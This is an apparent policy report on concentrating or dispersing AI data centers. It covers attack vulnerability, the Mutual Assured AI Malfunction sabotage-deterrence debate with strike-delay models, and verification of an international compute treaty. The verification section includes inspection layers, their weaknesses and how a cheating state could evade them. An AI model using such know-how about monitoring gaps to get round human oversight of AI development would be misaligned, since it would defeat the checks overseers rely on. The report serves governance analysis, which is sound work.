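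An attack on a data center could cost far less than the damage it causes, even if the claimed cost is much too low. If a $2 billion data center has a useful life of five years, losing six to twelve months of use wastes 10% to 20% of the investment, or $200 million to $400 million. That is at least 10,000 times the claimed cost of the attack. If the attack cost 100 times as much as claimed, the owner would still lose at least 100 times what the attacker spent.

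American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), published in June by a think tank in Washington, calls power disruptions, physical attacks and cyberattacks the most acute threats to AI data centers. Its evidence on physical attacks is mostly indirect:

| Claim | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| Physical security is a leading threat, according to 61% of data center professionals, up from 40% in 2024 | An industry survey of opinions, not a count of attacks |
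| Insiders cause five times as many breaches as outsiders | Industry surveys, with a citation to a study of data breaches |
| Anti-AI groups have attacked equipment at data centers | A Wired article about police warnings |
| Rival states are the likeliest and most capable intruders | Security firms' accounts in a business magazine |

The security firms in the last row sell protection, so they have a reason to emphasize the danger. But American companies don't have to report intrusions, and the think tank argues that they rarely do, so we would expect a short public record whether attacks are rare or just unreported. The think tank considers Americans more likely than foreign agents to physically attack a domestic site.

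*The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also calls for the government to protect AI infrastructure, which it defines to include data centers. But the threats listed in its summary are corrupted training data, copying of models, tampering with supplies, and flaws that spread from one widely used model to others, not physical attack. None of the three assessments estimates how likely an attack on an American site is to succeed.

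### One large target or many small ones

Guarding is cheaper per chip at a large site. A security control room or an air-defense battery costs roughly the same whether it protects 50,000 chips or a million, so splitting a million chips evenly among 20 sites requires 20 times as many of each. Fencing is also cheaper per chip at a large site, but the savings are smaller. The perimeter of a square site grows with the square root of its area, so splitting one site into 20 equal squares makes the total fence √20, or about 4.5, times as long.

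The American Security Project wants the United States to spend an extra $2 billion on cyber and physical defenses for AI data centers by 2030. It cites a property adviser's guide to construction costs for that figure, which is weak support. If the government and companies did spend $2 billion, the five largest American sites could have $400 million each, little more than 1% of what Abilene cost. Divided among a thousand small sites, the same money would come to only $2 million each, enough for some guards and cameras but not for air defense.

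A successful attack on a large site can do much more damage than one on a small site. Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time against a lightly guarded small site and 4% of the time against a heavily guarded large one. The table compares one large site with 20 small ones that have the same total compute. In the 20-attack case, the attacker strikes each small site once or the large site 20 times.

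| | One large site | Twenty small sites |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss from one attack | 4% | 4% |
| Average loss from 20 attacks | 56% | 80% |
| Chance of losing everything in 20 attacks | 56% | 1% |

With these numbers, the two layouts do equally well against a single attack. Against 20 attacks, the large site does better on average, because the attacker can disable it only once, while every success against a small site adds to the damage. But the large site's owner would probably lose everything, while some of the small sites would almost certainly survive. A company that runs services people's lives depend on should care more about the last row than about the averages.

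The example treats the large site as a single unit. Part of a campus with several separately powered buildings would often survive an attack, so the table exaggerates the danger to such a site. The success rates are also invented, and an attacker who found a way past the defenses would succeed much more than 4% of the time.

Small sites are also easier to hide. If the attacker could find only ten of the 20 small sites and attacked each twice, the average loss would fall from 80% to 48%, which is less than the average loss for the large site. A gigawatt campus is almost impossible to hide, as the Iranian video was meant to show. Most of the compute that Epoch AI hasn't located is probably at smaller sites, though military intelligence services, with better satellites and spies, would find more of it.

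A site's size makes less difference to how quickly a company can replace its chips. The world's installed stock of AI chips was growing by roughly 80,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents a day in late 2026, so replacing Abilene's chips would take about two weeks of global supply. Replacing the buildings and cooling would take much longer, though it might take less than the usual 24 months because the site would already have permits and a grid connection.

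Concentrated and dispersed layouts both rely on imports. American data centers use Chinese circuit boards, optical transceivers and cooling equipment, according to the American Security Project, and most advanced chips come from Taiwan. If a war cut off supplies from China or Taiwan, an American company might be unable to replace lost equipment at any price. It could strip parts from unfinished sites, which would be easier if it had many similar small sites. Harris and Harris warn that moving production of key components to the United States would take years.

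Experts disagree about whether to concentrate data centers or disperse them. Harris and Harris want the government to prepare for a new, fully secure AI data center of about a gigawatt, where the most important work would be concentrated. They also worry about theft of model weights, which would be harder to prevent across dispersed sites. The American Security Project is more worried about interruptions and wants additional data centers far apart, with enough spare capacity to take over if one goes down. Securing that spare capacity is difficult when only about 1% of data center capacity is available to rent.

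### Protective policy

American policy in 2025 and 2026 did more to speed up construction than to protect the sites. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security standards for data centers that do military and intelligence work. Nearly a year later, the government had not produced those standards, according to the American Security Project. A defense law for 2026 requires the Pentagon to study how to deter cyberattacks on its data systems, but that part of the law doesn't address physical attack.

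Both the American Security Project and Americans for Responsible Innovation want the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure. Sixteen sectors, including energy and water, have this status, and each has a federal agency responsible for managing its risks. AI data centers fall under several sectors, so no single agency leads the response to an attack on one. When deciding whether to add a sector, the federal government considers whether its parts have a common function, whether disruption would be debilitating, whether existing rules leave the risk poorly managed and whether coordination would help.

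A frontier AI campus probably already meets the last two conditions. Whether it meets the second is less clear, because companies could replace much of a lost site's capacity by pausing research elsewhere. The status would improve reporting of intrusions, which would fill the largest gap in the evidence, but it would not by itself provide guards or stop a drone.

Most data center security is designed to keep out intruders on the ground. After the Gulf strikes, Chris McGuire, a former technology official at the National Security Council, suggested that data centers in the Middle East might need missile defense. *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reported in September that the UAE was considering putting data centers underground. That would protect the chips better but make construction slower and more expensive.

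It isn't settled who would pay for air defense at large sites. According to the American Security Project, no legal framework defines what the United States owes to American-linked AI sites abroad, or who is liable if a war disables one. Governments also have a limited number of air-defense batteries, which they need for cities and military bases. They might spare enough for a few giant campuses but not for hundreds of small sites, so relying on air defense would give companies another reason to concentrate their chips.

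## Do exposed sites deter a war over AI or invite one?

Some strategists think rival states would be safer if their largest AI data centers stayed easy to attack. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They were writing about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

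### The case for staying vulnerable

The argument for MAIM runs as follows:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons so fast that it would dominate its rivals, and might even neutralize their nuclear forces.
2. Its rivals couldn't trust promises of restraint, so they would treat the project as a threat to their survival.
3. They would probably see it coming, because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings, and AI companies guard their secrets poorly.
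4. They could disrupt it with cyberattacks, covert sabotage or, as a last resort, missiles.
5. A state that expected this would hold back or negotiate.

Under MAIM, a state would attack a rival's AI project before it was finished. This differs from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff that the name recalls, in which each side can retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare such attacks to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. Their main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

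Hendrycks and his co-authors think states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and their proposals are meant to make those threats less dangerous. States would discuss red lines, start with mild forms of sabotage, let rivals check what their data centers were doing, and avoid hardening them in ways that looked like preparation for a race. They would also build data centers in rural areas, where an attack would kill fewer civilians, as Jason Ross Arnold explains in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Fewer deaths would make the threat more believable and all-out retaliation less likely. Being able to check what a data center was doing would help a rival avoid bombing one that only ran chatbots.

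All of this depends on compute staying concentrated and exposed. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers could train across many sites or build underground. A commenter on their essay who defends MAIM suggests that states might agree to centralize their compute even when they no longer had to, or threaten to attack any large underground data center. Companies now concentrate training mostly for convenience, so a government that wanted to race could, at a cost, remove the vulnerability that MAIM depends on.

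### Would the threat deter anyone?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticized MAIM in an analysis for the research institute RAND. One of their objections, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, is that a state loses its AI program whether it gives in or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well continue and risk the sabotage.

Suppose winning the race is worth *W*, a sabotaged project means a loss of *C*, and sabotage succeeds with probability *q*. Racing is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qC* on average, and halting is worth nothing. The threat of sabotage deters racing only if *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *C*). If *W* is ten times *C*, sabotage has to succeed about 91% of the time.

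Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states should aim their threats at especially risky methods, such as a recursion, to push developers toward safer ones. A developer that gives up the risky method can then still pursue slower, open development. If that is worth *A*, the threat deters once *q* is greater than (*W* − *A*)/(*W* + *C*). With *A* at half of *W*, the threshold falls from 91% to 45%. MAIM is therefore much more promising as a threat against a particular method of building AI than against building it at all, if rivals can tell which method a developer is using.

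Arnold doubts that they can. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centers, but progress also comes from better algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Arnold worries that a government might mistake a large cloud-computing project for a race to superintelligence and attack it, or miss a real breakthrough and lose. The worry is reasonable because training a frontier model may take only a small part of a large campus, and an analyst looking at the cooling units couldn't tell what the rest of the chips were doing.

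*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds the argument circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat. MIRI also expects automation of AI research to increase gradually, so no single step would clearly justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is only partly convincing, because countries have no routine reason to launch such an attack, whereas AI companies always have commercial reasons to automate a little more of their research.

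Retaliation is a harder problem for MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China would risk nuclear war even if it used no missiles. Using missiles would be riskier because, according to Delaney in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, China apparently has no long-range missiles that the United States could recognize in flight as non-nuclear. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack. That is true of the sabotage itself, but the state that orders it still has to consider how the victim will respond.

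They also say that many of these complaints are really about racing to superintelligence, because sudden breakthroughs and poor intelligence about rivals would tempt governments to attack even without MAIM. This seems right, and it narrows the dispute to what MAIM would add, which is communication, inspection and a choice to remain exposed. Governments could communicate and allow inspections without leaving their sites exposed.

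*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more modestly that the threat of attack could keep a leading developer from rushing ahead, making a large lead harder to achieve. The threat may stop working if AI helps developers block cyberattacks reliably.

### First strikes and closing windows

Nuclear strategists have long worried about weapons that are powerful but easy to destroy. Bombers on an open airfield can devastate an enemy if they take off in time, but they are useless if the enemy's bombers destroy them on the ground, so in a crisis both sides have a reason to attack first.

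*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a formula. A nuclear first strike becomes attractive when victory is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the chance that the strike disables the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from a nuclear war and I is an upfront cost. If I is negligible and π is 10%, victory has to be worth nine times the damage. If π is 90%, it needs to be worth only a ninth of the damage. Missile submarines, which are hard to find, help to keep π low.

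Data centers don't fit this theory neatly. Arnold describes a spiral in which each government attacks because it expects the other to attack first. But a country that had lost all its data centers would still have its missiles, so the attacker's own data centers would be no safer than before. The spiral would be more plausible if armed forces depended on AI at a few known sites, because destroying one might weaken the victim's ability to hit back. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes clusters that train and run military AI as plausible targets and compares them to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists.

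A government might also attack because it expected to be helpless later. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models an AI race in which the winner dominates the loser so completely that the loser can't strike back. Fear of retaliation therefore doesn't restrain the leader as it does in a nuclear standoff. MAIM is an attempt to create that fear before the race is over.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. According to the paper, such a war is hard to imagine between the United States and China, since both have nuclear weapons and AI development looks harmless from outside. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and either country might take a similar risk if the other's AI were visibly and rapidly improving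 itself.

Exposed sites can make acting on this motive look easier, though they don't create it. A leader who wouldn't start a general war might approve an attack on three remote buildings, expecting it to stay limited. MAIM's supporters want leaders to have that option because it makes the threat credible. But it also makes an attack more likely, and the victim might not see that attack as limited.

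Strikes on data centers have started to come up in policy debates. In September 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reported a former official's proposal that the United States consider striking Chinese data centers and begin preparing drills. The official is Jacob Stokes, whom WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) connects with the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. In its headline, WinFuture went further and said that the United States should bomb the data centers. Such contingency plans would support MAIM, but Chinese officials could easily read them as preparation for an attack.

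### How much time would a strike gain?

One quantitative model estimates how long attacks on compute would delay superintelligence. It sets a target for effective compute, which is physical computing capacity multiplied by software efficiency, and calculates how much later a developer reaches that target when some of the compute is removed. It projects US and Chinese compute using a published forecast and Epoch AI's data, with China's share of the world total falling from 14% to 9% by the time of the attack. In the model, software improves faster as developers get more compute and AI systems take over more of the research.

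| Attack | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| Largest data centers, 50% to 90% of existing compute | Very little delay |
| Chip factories and packaging plants | Peak delay nearly ten times longer, but much less if the attack comes late |
| Both together | Similar peak delay, but later attacks still have an effect |
| Both, followed by destruction of 90% of new compute every month | Much longer delay |

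In the model, attacks in the final year before superintelligence delayed it by at most three years. Across all the scenarios, the model's builder suggests a delay of roughly one to five years.

Losing 90% of existing compute matters so little because most of the compute that a developer will use doesn't exist yet. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips grows 2.6-fold a year, as the world's does, and a single attack destroys 90% of it without affecting later deliveries. The country then has 0.1 units instead of 1. A year later it has 1.7 instead of 2.6, which puts it about five months behind where it would have been.

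| Time since the attack | Setback after losing 50% | Setback after losing 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 9 months | 29 months |
| One year | 3 months | 5 months |
| Two years | 1 month | 2 months |

An attack therefore gains the most time if it comes just before the developer needs the chips, but by then there are more chips to destroy. Attacking chip factories works best early, when a government would have little evidence that the danger was real.

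The model's builder expects an effective attack to require at least several dozen targets, some with several buildings. An attack on the United States would probably require more. The country has 72% of the world's AI compute, so half of its compute is 36% of the world total. All 99 sites in Epoch's database hold an estimated 46% of the world total. Even if all of them were American, China would have to destroy more than three-quarters of their combined capacity to eliminate half of US compute, and its armed forces have trouble operating so far from home. Attacking the factories that make Nvidia's chips would also damage China's own supply.

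The defender can make up for many losses by pooling its remaining chips. In the model, the government gives 90% of them to the leading developer, which uses them only for research. This nearly cancels the effect of the combined attack. If the attacker hits only the chip supply, for example by blockading Taiwan, the leading developer can end up with more compute than it would otherwise have had.

Pooling compute could offset large losses from an attack. At the end of 2025, the United States had about 11.5 million H100e, assuming its share of running chips was 72%, and OpenAI used 1.74 million. An attack would have had to destroy 83% of American compute to leave a pooled project with less than OpenAI had before the attack. If the project stopped serving customers, the attack would have had to destroy 92% to leave it with less than OpenAI had been using for research and training. The attacker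 would still gain the time engineers needed to make different companies' chips work together.

These results assume that the defender keeps building as fast as before. Investors might not want to pay for new sites that could be attacked, and OpenAI's delay in signing a lease in Abu Dhabi may be an early example. If construction stopped for a year after an attack that destroyed 90% of the chips, the country would be 17 months behind after two years, rather than two months behind. The government could pay for new sites itself or negotiate, and the model can't predict which is more likely. It estimates what sabotage achieves against a country that refuses to give in, which is only part of what a government needs to know about deterrence.

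The assumption that software progress accelerates also matters. If an attack leaves a developer with a tenth of the compute it needs, better software alone makes up the shortage in 25 months if software efficiency triples every year, or in eight months if it grows 30-fold a year. Slower progress would make an attack more effective, but it would also make a rival's lead grow more slowly, so there would be less reason to attack. The model also accounts for software research needing compute for experiments, which limits how much acceleration helps the defender.

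Evidence on milder sabotage is thin but points the same way. MIRI's essay describes tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both projects slowed down, but neither stopped. The essay also mentions Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. AI chips belong to many organizations with different equipment, so a similar attack on them would be hard to spread before operators switched off the power.

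### Delaney's estimate

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reviewed the debate and gave rough odds. Delaney assumes that the United States leads in AI and China considers sabotage, and divides the argument into three claims.

| Claim | Probability, if the claims above it are true |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose its power almost completely if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% |
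| China acts to prevent this and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. The result is sensitive to these inputs, which are one person's judgments. Raising all three by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering them by ten gives 15%.

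The 25% figure also covers less than Delaney's description suggests. The second claim already includes a six-month delay, so these numbers imply a 42% chance of such a delay, whether or not the United States backs down. That 42% includes a 17% chance that China's sabotage succeeds and the United States doesn't back down. Some of those cases would end in a longer race, but they are also the most likely to end in a major war. The estimate also doesn't clearly account for threats that work without an attack, though Delaney notes that a government expecting sabotage might choose not to race.

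Delaney suggests that whether MAIM would be good for the world depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would help researchers make superintelligence safe, and whether one prefers a future that China and the United States share to one that the United States dominates. Someone who thinks that safety is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept a considerable risk of war to get one.

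### Siting as a matter of strategy

People who disagree about MAIM should also want to build data centers differently. Delaney lists policies for each side.

| | To make MAIM work | To let the United States race despite it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Remote places, away from cities and vital infrastructure | Many sites, with training distributed among them |
| Physical protection | Leave sites exposed | Harden sites before an attack |
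| Cybersecurity | Stop short of the highest level, so that rivals can spy and sabotage without missiles | As strong as possible |
| Message to China | Superintelligence is dangerous, and a race would threaten China too | The United States won't crush China, but will punish sabotage severely |

American companies haven't followed either plan. Stargate Abilene is far from any large city, but Colossus 2 is in Memphis, and one of the world's densest clusters is a short drive from Washington. An attack on the power supply in such places would affect many people who have nothing to do with AI. Building new sites in remote areas would reduce that danger whether or not MAIM is right, but it would also make rivals more willing to consider an attack.

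Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach to MAIM. It proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to keep operating through an attack, drawing on changes that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A rival that expects to gain little from an attack has less reason to launch one. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances.

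Assurances would have to address other countries' fear that the United States would use powerful AI to threaten their survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could show that it wouldn't. The options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow, limiting some capabilities through hardware, and changing who in government may use the systems and how. Delaney is skeptical that promises made before the United States gained overwhelming power would bind it afterward.

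Supporters of MAIM have a serious argument against making data centers more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. If data centers were exposed, a frightened government could attack a few buildings instead of a country. But the strike model suggests that a small attack wouldn't achieve much against the United States, which has too many chips and replaces them too quickly. A government that understood this would either give up on sabotage or plan a much larger attack, and leaving the biggest sites exposed wouldn't prevent the larger attack.

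MIRI proposes drawing the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. This would give governments more time and something they can count. It would also reverse MAIM's preference for large sites, because a big enough campus would be a violation. If companies dispersed their chips to comply, their compute would be harder to monitor, unless the limit also applied to each country's total.

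Sites abroad complicate all of these plans. A rival could attack an American company's campus in the Gulf to show that it was serious, with less risk of nuclear retaliation than if it attacked American soil. But such a campus holds only a small part of the company's compute, and the host country would suffer much of the damage from a dispute over AI projects it doesn't control.

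## Are a few large sites easier to inspect and secure?

Governments can oversee AI development much more easily if they know where it happens. A gigawatt campus needs permits, and satellites can photograph its substation and rows of cooling equipment. A group of 300 H100 chips draws only about 210 kW, similar to a large supermarket.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons to govern AI through its chips. Large groups of chips are detectable, their owners can deny people access to them, their capacity is easy to measure, and only a few companies can make them. Data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to control because people can easily copy them.

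The US government had already begun to use this approach. Under an executive order of October 2023, companies had to report the location and capacity of any computing cluster that was in a single data center, had fast internal connections, and exceeded 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100e. Each of the five largest sites now has at least 15 times that capacity. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that American, European and British policies all relied on companies' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical check.

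### Registering and gathering the chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI went much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, so frontier training would stop, though companies could keep running existing models.

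Countries would have to register every group of chips with more than 16 H100e (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) and keep it in a declared facility. The register would list each group's location, chip types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. Countries would update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Large data centers could stay in place and remain privately owned. Owners of clusters below about 1,000 H100e would generally have to move their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

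The plan therefore requires countries to concentrate their chips. If inspectors couldn't keep up with the number of locations, they could ask a country to move its chips to fewer sites. Scher and colleagues' estimates for different cluster sizes help explain why.

| Cluster size | How hard it is to find | Time to reach 10^24 operations | When it should be under monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | Easy | 3 hours | Day 1 |
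| 10,000 H100e | Probably easy | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 H100e | Unclear | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 H100e | Possibly quite difficult below this size | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 H100e | Difficult | 2 years | Year 2 |

The times assume that chips run at half their peak 8-bit rate. Satellite images and electricity data work well for finding clusters above 10,000 H100e but help little below 1,000, where authorities would depend more on sales records and informants. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to find and gather all their clusters, but the smallest ones will probably take up to two years, according to an appendix.

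Large clusters may also become less necessary. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, training that needs 10,000 H100e today would need about 1,100 in two years and 370 in three, which is too few for satellites to find reliably. The draft would therefore restrict research into more efficient training and into training outside monitored facilities. The restriction would probably cover work such as Google's Decoupled DiLoCo method, which was published five months after the draft.

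### How many inspectors?

Suppose 100 large sites have a combined 15 million H100e, roughly the capacity of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database. Suppose also that each site needs ten permanent inspectors, each costing $200,000 a year.

| Average size of site | Number of sites | Inspectors | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 H100e | 100 | 1,000 | $200 million |
| 10,000 H100e | 1,500 | 15,000 | $3 billion |
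| 300 H100e | 50,000 | 500,000 | $100 billion |

Inspecting the sites in the first row would be comparable to what governments already do for nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, and American regulators post two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. The last row has about 70 times as many sites as the agency monitors.

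The table exaggerates the difference, because nobody would post ten people at a cluster of 300 chips. Pairs of inspectors could instead travel between clusters, checking one a day for 200 days a year. Visiting all 50,000 clusters every month would then take 6,000 people, six times as many as the large sites need. At least one monthly visit would fall within any banned training run at a single cluster, because 300 H100e would need 39 days to reach 10^24 operations.

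The number of sites hardly affects some checks. If 1% of registered chips are missing from their stated locations, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). The chance is about the same whether the register lists one million chips or 30 million, and inspectors would need at most 300 visits. But sampling the register can't reveal unregistered chips, or what the registered ones are doing.

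Inspecting a hundred sites also wouldn't be enough today. Even perfect inspection of every site in Epoch AI's database would miss more than half of the world's AI compute.

### What inspectors could learn on site

Someone walking through a data center can count racks but can't see which model they are training. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspectors' task into four parts:

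1. Confirm that the chips did the work their operator declared.
2. Confirm that this work complied with the rules.
3. Make sure that known sites did no undeclared work.
4. Make sure that there are no undeclared sites.

A government that wanted to cheat would do it wherever it was least likely to be caught, so an inspection system is about as strong as its weakest check. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations at declared sites but find only 30% of hidden sites, a careful cheater would build a hidden site and face a 30% risk of being caught. Concentration helps most with finding hidden sites, because a country with a few known campuses has fewer plausible places for a hidden one.

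Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle do all four tasks, so the layers would back each other up.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the models, data and code they ran | Researchers have often broken such features |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
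| Analog sensors | Power and other readings show whether declared work explains all the computing | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Staff give inconsistent answers about a violation | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies collect their own evidence | Other countries can't easily check it |

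With analog sensors, for example, the operator would first declare what its chips had been doing. Inspectors would repeat random segments of a declared training run on their own computers and check whether the results nearly matched. They would then estimate the site's total computing from power readings and compare it with the declared work.

These readings have a margin of error, which matters more at a big site. Sensors that could miss 5% of the computing at Colossus 2 could miss the output of about 74,000 H100 equivalents, nearly as many as Huawei has at Horinger. That much hardware could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in four hours. Sensors with the same error could miss as much computing across many small sites with the same total capacity, but it would be split among those sites.

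Concentration saves less on equipment than on inspectors. A large site can share cameras and secure rooms, but the number of taps and sensors depends mostly on the number of chips or racks. Trustworthy security features in the chips could make much of this equipment unnecessary. If the features proved untrustworthy, replacing just 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The verification layers that rely on people are closest to ready. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and any of them might report a violation. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people will know enough to report one, though data centers will still need builders and technicians.

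Among technical methods, Ansari considers cloud companies' billing records and rough power monitoring usable now. Software has identified AI training from cluster data with 95% accuracy, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against operators who try to evade detection. Power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation. Meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so they could not be common before mid-2032 even if work began now.

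Inspection of inference is even less advanced. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) says existing compute thresholds apply to training, not inference. It rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference and finds none adequate against a highly capable state running a model itself. Scher and colleagues agree that it is easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research. In August 2025 they thought existing models were too weak for this to matter much. Models have improved a great deal since then, so inspectors might correctly report that a campus was only running finished models and still miss the most dangerous work there.

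Inspectors can also give only a warning, and a large site leaves little time to act on it. If a government expelled them from a site as big as Colossus 2, the site's chips could do 10^26 operations in about 32 hours at 30% of their peak rate. A real training run would take longer, because engineers can't split the work that efficiently across all the chips. But a government with the same hardware in thousands of small clusters would first have to connect them. Scher and colleagues recognize that a country with a stock of AI chips could break out of the agreement quickly. They considered destroying the chips, but preferred to rely on monitoring and a credible threat of enforcement.

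### If development spreads out

Low-communication training and dispersed inference could make frontier AI development harder to detect from outside, because neither requires a giant campus. In September 2025, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could regulate compute, told Transformer that people overstated this worry. Only about a dozen companies owned enough chips for frontier training, even counting the chips at all their sites, and governments could track what those companies bought. Cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts of compute and could share that information with the government.

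Heim and Pilz also argued that the separate sites would still be too big to hide and that connecting them would require conspicuous fiber-optic construction. The point about fiber is now weaker because Google's 2026 experiments suggest that sites can train a model together over much smaller links. The points about owners and purchases don't depend on how developers train their models.

Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They treat satellite images and visits to suspicious buildings only as supplements to the six layers, partly because training may spread over smaller clusters. Tracking chips and encouraging whistleblowers could still work if it does.

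Tracking would begin at the factory, because so few companies are involved in chip production that it is relatively easy to monitor. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines they require, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips use. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would follow chips from fabrication through packaging and assembly to installation at a declared site. Any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The same rules would have to cover China's growing chip industry, which is one reason the treaty depends on China's cooperation.

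Tracking chips from the factory doesn't cover those already sold. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, today's chips will be at most 38% of the total in a year and 15% in two. But Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share. One percent of a stock of 30 million H100e is 300,000, slightly more than Anthropic's Lake Mariner site has. An estimated 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, more than twice that number, and their official sales records probably don't show where they ended up.

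### Protecting model weights

Protection against theft, like protection against attack, costs less per chip at a large site, but a large site also has more to steal. Brookings lists chips, proprietary software, training data and model weights among the valuables in an advanced AI data center, and names foreign intelligence services, non-state groups and insiders as possible threats.

Unlike chips, model weights aren't divided up when a company spreads its computing across more sites. A site with 5% of the company's chips may hold a complete copy of its best model, so a thief would gain as much there as at the main campus. If 20 sites each have an independent 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 18%. One large site holding the only copy would be safer if its annual risk were below 18%. It would attract the most skilled spies, but with 20 times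 the security budget of a small site, it should keep its risk well below that.

This advantage disappears once a company has to run the model at many sites to serve users, or lets cloud companies run it for their own customers. Concentration can therefore better protect a model that a company uses only for its own research than one it has released.

Concentration has mixed effects on the risk from insiders. A large campus probably has fewer staff with access than 20 small sites combined, because each small site needs its own technicians on every shift. But it has more than any one small site, and a dishonest employee at a shared campus such as Colossus 2 might also reach the secrets of several companies.

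Inspectors would be insiders too, and some would come from rival countries. A thousand inspectors at 100 large sites would be less of a security problem than many thousands with access to small sites. Baker and colleagues suggest analyzing sensitive data on separate computers that both sides help to secure. The inspected country would control everything that left the computer room, and that might be only a verdict of compliant or not compliant. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would bar inspectors from taking any data or storage devices out of a training facility.

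A register of sites could also help an enemy choose targets. Sastry and colleagues warn that spies would want the information about compute that companies give to regulators. Baker and colleagues are less concerned about locations, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A register would reveal little about the biggest AI sites, since anyone can already look them up, but much more about small sites that the public doesn't know about.

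### Whose law reaches the sites?

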